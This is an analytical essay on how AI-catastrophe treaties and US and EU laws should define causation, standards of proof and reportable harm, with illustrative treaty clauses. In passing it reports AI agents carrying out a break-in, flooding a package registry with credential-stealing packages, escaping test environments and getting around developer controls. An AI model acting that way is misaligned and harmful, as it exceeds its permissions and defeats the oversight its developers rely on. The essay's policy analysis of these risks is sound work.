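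The duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models is looser about causation but less clear about harm. They must report serious incidents, and an incident counts if it "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to property or certain other results. Two OpenAI models were involved in the Hugging Face break-in, an internal one that did most of the damage and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's indirect role was enough to bring the incident under the Act and that the report then also had to cover the internal model, so nobody had to work out how much each model contributed.

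It was uncertain whether a break-in with no physical damage counted as "serious". The European Commission reads the rule to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its reading does not bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not a May incident in which its agents flooded a registry of software packages and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. A low standard of proof for the causal link is of little use if the company can decide that the harm does not count.

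### Graver charges need stronger proof

The International Court of Justice applies different standards of proof to different questions. It requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, such as that a state itself committed genocide. For the charge that Serbia failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. In its 2022 reparation judgment against Uganda, it said that responsibility must be proved to a higher standard than the amount of damage, for which some flexibility is needed. It awarded $225 million for harm to people, although it could only estimate that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths.

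To prove that a government deliberately gave attackers a dangerous AI model, the accusing state would need conclusive evidence, such as intercepted orders or a defector's testimony. No ratio from a trial could provide that. Novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues scored about 5.4 times as high on a test of practical virology problems with AI as without it, and even that ratio gives a probability of causation of only 82%.

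The charge that a government failed to supervise its developers is less grave, and the accusing state could prove it from inspection reports and missing safeguards without estimating the probability of causation. Drafters who want a workable agreement should therefore define the main breach as a failure to supervise. Otherwise the seriousness of a catastrophe could lead the court to apply its strictest standard of proof in the cases where the evidence is likely to be poorest. Drafters can also state the standard in the treaty, since parties are free to agree on "more likely than not" for compensation and a lower standard for an investigation.

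### What each position requires someone to prove

| Position | What somebody must prove | Most useful evidence | Who is best placed to provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for causation | That the harm would not have happened without the AI system | The attacker's skills, plans and alternatives, with trial results as a starting point | The state where he lived and prepared |
| Substantial contribution | That the model gave significant help and the attacker used it | The model's logs and the attacker's notes | The host state for the logs, the investigating state for the notes |
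| Marginal uplift | That the model raises a defined person's ability by a stated amount | An uplift trial | The developer, or an international body with access to the model |
| No causal test | That somebody built a forbidden model or gave forbidden help | Inspections, chip records and logs | Inspectors and the host state |

Under a but-for test, a state other than the accuser or the model's host may be best placed to provide evidence. If a man prepares in one country, uses a model from a second and attacks a third, the police who search his home will know most about whether he could have carried out the attack without the model. A treaty that uses a but-for test therefore needs to require every party to share evidence, whichever state bears the burden of proof.

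The substantial contribution test avoids most of the statistics, since neither RR nor *s* matters if the treaty excludes arguments about rival models. A presumption fits this test well, because proving the basic facts that trigger it nearly proves the contribution itself.

A marginal uplift standard requires most of the proof before release, when there is no victim to carry the burden. Suppose a trial is as inconclusive as Active Site's about whether a model exceeds the treaty's threshold. If a regulator must prove that it does, the developer can release the model without the treaty's controls. Requiring the developer to prove that the model is below the threshold would keep the controls in force until somebody runs a better trial. The developer has the model and the money, and wants the release, so it should reasonably pay for that trial. An outside body should choose the tasks and the measure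 of success, because a developer that carries the burden has a strong incentive to design a trial that its model will pass.

If a rule has no causal test, the parties argue about whether what it prohibits happened. That is usually easier to prove, but how easy depends on how the rule is drafted. LawAI criticises a category in California's SB 53 that requires a report only if a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer cannot judge with confidence. It recommends using observable events instead, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. An inspector can use records to establish that a model left its test environment, and does not have to estimate what would have happened if it had stayed.

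## How far each standard reaches and what it asks of states

The table shows how the four positions apply to the five cases, using a careful version of each standard. The but-for clause concerns a catastrophe of this scale at this time. The contribution clause requires help specific to the attack, regardless of rival models. The uplift clause uses a baseline without AI. The rule without a causal test forbids both expert help with weapons and unsupervised agents that break into other people's systems.

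| Case | But-for causation | Substantial contribution | Marginal uplift | No causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrained man | Yes, unless he had another model or helper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: faster, larger attack | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the clause measures expected harm or time saved | Only if the rule lists that kind of help |
| C: three equal models | No | Yes, for the model he used | Yes, for all three | Yes, for all three |
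| D: autonomous agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| E: translation and scheduling | Probably not | No | No | No |

Small changes in wording would reverse several of these verdicts. In case C, a but-for clause would apply if its counterfactual removed all AI systems at once, and an uplift clause would not apply if its baseline included rival models. The standards also cover different companies. A contribution clause covers the developer whose model the attacker used, while an uplift clause covers all three developers because it depends on what their models can do. Covering all three is better for prevention, since the next attacker may choose another model, but it is a poor basis for compensation because two of the companies had nothing to do with the deaths.

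A list of forbidden kinds of help could miss Case B. A skilled team might use the model to analyse data and plan purchases, which doesn't look like weapons advice, even though the time saved leads to 2,000 more deaths.

### Missed catastrophes and ordinary tools

The but-for test misses more catastrophes as AI spreads. Open-weight models now catch up with closed ones within months, so most attackers will soon have a choice of equally useful models, as in case C. A strict but-for clause might therefore stop covering attacks that use a new capability within a year of that capability's appearance.

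An uplift clause misses disasters without an attacker, as in case D, so drafters who choose uplift need a separate rule for autonomous systems.

A standard that required only that AI "contributed to" the harm would cover so much that the agreement would become a general counter-terrorism treaty. A limit on training computation would cover a very large model that only forecasts the weather, but miss a small one that a laboratory had trained to design toxins.

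### What each standard asks of a state

A narrow standard can still require an intrusive investigation. Few events would meet a but-for test, but investigators applying it would have to work out what each attacker would have done without AI. They would want police files, interviews with people who knew the attacker, and perhaps intelligence reports. In case B they would also have to judge whether the police would have caught the team during the extra eighteen months it would have needed without the model. A government may find a foreign ruling on its police harder to accept than a request for a company's logs.

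A contribution clause covers more events but requires less evidence about each, and outsiders judge only whether the help mattered.

An uplift clause applies before anyone is hurt, so it affects every developer of a sufficiently capable model. To check compliance, outsiders must either have access to a version without safeguards or trust the host state's own trial. The results are sensitive because a report on which steps a model makes easier could help an attacker choose a model.

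States could keep most of this material within their borders. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in July, would have the government license private evaluators to assess the largest developers. The evaluators could see unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A treaty could similarly let national evaluators see everything but send only their methods and findings to an international body.

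Without a causal test, the burden on a state depends on the rule. A limit on computation exposes a great deal of domestic activity but leaves little to judgement, while a rule about dangerous capabilities may do the opposite. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan American bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems "deemed capable" of catastrophic harm, without anyone having to connect them to any deaths. In a treaty, however, states would first have to agree on who decides whether a system is that dangerous, and few would let a committee of rival states decide.

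Drafters can limit outside interference through the standard of review, which is how closely an international body re-examines a state's decision. World Trade Organization panels, for example, may not overturn a government's assessment of the facts in an anti-dumping case if it was unbiased and objective, even if they would have reached a different conclusion. An AI treaty could apply the same standard to a state's trial of a domestic developer's model.

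Such deference would be risky if states could also weigh a model's benefits against its dangers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has done enough if its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. This test makes some sense within one country, where the same public receives the benefits and bears much of the risk. But under a treaty, a state could weigh its own economic gains against deaths that would mostly happen abroad.

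### The argument over narrow wording

Governments that want to protect their sovereignty have good reasons to prefer narrow wording. Officials and tribunals tend to apply loose wording to situations the negotiators never discussed, and a state cannot then amend the treaty by itself. A government may also abuse a broad power or use it clumsily. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for everyone who was not an American citizen. If a government can do that overnight to one of its own companies, other states will wonder what a treaty body might do to theirs. Coverage also depends on who joins, since a narrow agreement that included the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers and a broad one without them would not.

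The opposing argument is that several reasonable limits can add up to an agreement that covers very little. Apart from the size of the harm, the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk contains six conditions:

- the risk is foreseeable;
- it is material;
- the developer's activity will materially contribute to the harm;
- the harm arises from a single incident;
- the model does one of the things on a list;
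- the danger does not come from information that is already public.

If each of the six conditions leaves out a tenth of the disasters that negotiators had in mind, and the conditions are independent, the definition covers about 53% of those disasters (0.9⁶). The figures are invented, but negotiators who debate each condition separately could easily miss the combined effect.

An exclusion for governments could remove even more. SB 53 and the federal proposals leave out risk from lawful activity of the federal government. If a treaty excluded the lawful activity of every member's government, each state could decide through its own laws whether the treaty covered its military and intelligence systems. Governments will insist on some such exemption, but drafters could limit it to the use of AI in armed conflict, where the laws of war already apply.

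### One incident or many

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states that have enacted laws on the most capable AI models: California, New York and Illinois. All three count only deaths or damage from a single incident. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June, set the same threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft left out the words "single incident".

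Suppose attackers in forty towns use the same model's guidance to make a poison, and ten people die in each town. No single attack kills more than 50 people, so the state laws would not count the 400 deaths as a catastrophe unless a court treated the attacks as one incident. The June draft would add up the deaths from all forty attacks.

Adding up small harms also has a drawback. If unsupervised agents committed 200,000 thefts averaging $6,000 each, the total would be $1.2 billion, and the thefts could count as a catastrophe under the June draft. A government could fairly reply that fraud is a matter for its own police, even on this scale.

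A treaty could add up deaths from all incidents within a year that involved substantially the same help from the same AI system, but assess property damage separately for each incident. The forty poisonings would then fall under the agreement and the thefts would not.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, but its July text restored the single-incident limit and changed several other parts of the definition.

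| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Causal link clause | Harm "as a result of" a model's conduct | Developer's activity "will materially contribute to" the harm |
| Number of incidents | No limit | "a single incident" |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same, and cyber |
| Help with weapons | "assistance that is not publicly available" | The same |
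| General public-information exclusion | None | Information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model |
| Fall in share prices | Not excluded from property damage | Excluded |

The June draft's causal link clause may be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's, although it looks looser because it doesn't mention a material contribution. In *Burrage*, the Supreme Court read "results from" in a drug law as a but-for test, and a court could read "as a result of" in the June draft the same way. The developer in case C might then fall outside the June draft but not the FRONTIER Act.

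The phrase "not publicly available" could still help that developer under either text. If three companies offer the same help with a weapon, each can argue that the public could get it from the other two. The FRONTIER Act's general exclusion prevents this argument because it does not count information from other foundation models, but the phrase about assistance has no such limit. A court might read the two provisions together. A treaty should state in both places that other AI systems do not count.

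SB 53 probably does not cover an attack in which a hacker directs every step. By adding the word "cyber", the FRONTIER Act could cover that attack if the hacker's program counts as a "cyber weapon", a term that its definitions section does not explain. The rule on share prices also matters for cyberattacks. If a break-in cut a company's market value by $2 billion and did little other damage, its shareholders could argue that it met the June draft's threshold, but it would not meet the FRONTIER Act's.

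Both texts require developers to report loss of control of a model even if it causes no harm, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable.

The FRONTIER Act is still changing. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Drafters who want to borrow the July definitions will need to check them against the new text.

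State bills also vary. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which is separate from the law Illinois enacted, uses SB 1047's phrase "caused or materially enabled by" and sets the threshold at 100 people.

### The European Union's wider scope

The European Union regulates "systemic risk" from general-purpose models, which is a broader category than catastrophe. According to CSIS, systemic risk includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights, environmental harm and large-scale manipulation. The EU also sets a lower threshold for training computation and can designate models below it individually.

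Suppose a model runs a disinformation campaign that changes the result of a national election, and nobody dies. That could be a systemic risk in the EU, but it would not meet the casualty or damage thresholds in the American bills. A global agreement with the EU's scope would have to define manipulation, and governments that censor their own press would have a say in the definition. That is a strong reason to leave such harms out of a catastrophe-only agreement. The EU could keep its wider rules at home as long as the treaty set a minimum standard and let members go further.

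Disruption of infrastructure is a better candidate for a treaty. If a cyberattack cuts off a country's electricity for two weeks in winter, many people will probably die, but officials may need months to count the deaths and decide which ones the blackout caused. A clause covering the loss of an essential service for a stated number of people and days would let the treaty apply without waiting for that count.

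### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control. If that list is complete, the bill would not cover a model that helped people make nerve gas.

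TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

The word "imminently" may narrow the power more than the casualty threshold does. Suppose a model has a 5% chance each year of helping someone like the man in case A carry out a mass killing. On any given day an attack is unlikely and nobody knows who the attacker would be, so a judge might well find no imminent risk. But the chance of at least one such attack over ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

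The July FRONTIER Act also limits emergency orders to "imminent catastrophic risk", but defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading of that definition, a risk is present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if an attack is years away. Treaty drafters who use "imminent" should specify whether the risk or the disaster must be imminent.

The two proposals differ most in whether a model stays available while the government makes its case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model and then defend the decision at a hearing, where the government would carry the burden of proof. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until the government won in court.

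Critics objected to this and much else in the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and LawAI's Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

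The draft would also have overridden several state laws and barred state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Nat Purser, of the auditing organisation AVERI, argued that a law that overrides state protections should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

Anthropic's spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies" that would require testing and let the government block dangerous deployments. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some other objections. Hashim himself says the draft handles company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research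 better than the FRONTIER Act does.

A state worried about its sovereignty might ask a treaty body for much the same protections: a high threshold, an independent judge and no deference to the accuser. These are reasonable when the penalty is severe and permanent. For a temporary suspension, the FRONTIER Act's sequence is safer, because many people could die if a suspension is wrongly delayed, whereas a developer suspended by mistake loses some weeks of sales.

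Newer American bills rely less on an imminent threat. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Governments would find either system much harder to accept from an international body than from their own legislature.

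### Three tiers

Drafters can use different causal link clauses within one agreement, with a loose link where the duty is light and a strict one where the consequences are severe. The three clauses below are illustrative, and their numbers are placeholders.

The first tier is reporting:

> *Illustrative clause 1.* Each party shall report, within 72 hours of learning of it, any event that killed more than 50 people if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that an AI system contributed, directly or indirectly. Each party shall also report any escape of an AI system from its developer's control.

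Security services would object that this covers nearly every large attack, including case E, and could expose an ongoing investigation. The first report could therefore be a single page, with details to follow. Developers would object to the second sentence because agents may escape often during testing, as California alleges OpenAI's have. The treaty could let developers report minor escapes together once a month, although they would then decide which escapes were minor.

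The second tier requires safeguards and combines an uplift test with a rule for autonomous systems:

> *Illustrative clause 2.* Each party shall require effective safeguards for any AI system that (a) at least doubles the chance that a person described in Annex 1 completes an attack listed in Annex 2, or raises it by five percentage points, compared with that person's chance without any AI system; or (b) can carry out an act listed in Annex 3 without meaningful human supervision.

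Open-weight developers and their governments would object most strongly, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. For models above the threshold, the clause would probably amount to a ban on publishing the weights. Developers of closed models would object that current trials cannot reliably detect a doubling, and would resist carrying the burden of proof when a trial is inconclusive.

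Safety and consumer groups would object that "effective" is too weak. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations asked for binding standards that the government sets and companies cannot write for themselves. They could reasonably want the treaty to specify minimum safeguards in another annex. People who want to stop superintelligence development would object that the clause lets companies build dangerous systems as long as they guard them.

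The third tier covers compensation and sanctions:

> *Illustrative clause 3.* A party that failed to enforce Article 2 for an AI system used in a catastrophe shall pay compensation if, more likely than not, no catastrophe of comparable scale would have happened within two years if nobody had had access to AI systems covered by Article 2. Other parties may impose sanctions only if that party also knew of its failure and did not correct it.

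This is a but-for test that removes all the covered AI systems at once. In case C, the state hosting the developer of the model the attacker used would therefore have to pay, and it would object that the attacker could have used a rival's model instead. Case B would also qualify.

Victims' families would object that they could rarely prove what an attacker would have done without AI. Under this clause, they would also receive nothing from a state that had enforced the safeguards properly. A shared fund with a lower standard of proof could compensate them, but states with large AI industries would probably have to finance most of it.

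A tiered agreement also discourages honest reporting, because a state that files a report under the first clause may be giving claimants evidence to use under the third. International aviation rules deal with a similar problem by separating accident investigations, which aim to prevent future accidents, from proceedings about blame. An AI treaty could stop claimants from using the report as evidence but still let them demand the underlying logs. Some governments would still delay a report while their lawyers studied the logs, so the treaty would need a penalty for late reporting that applied whether or not AI had caused the deaths.
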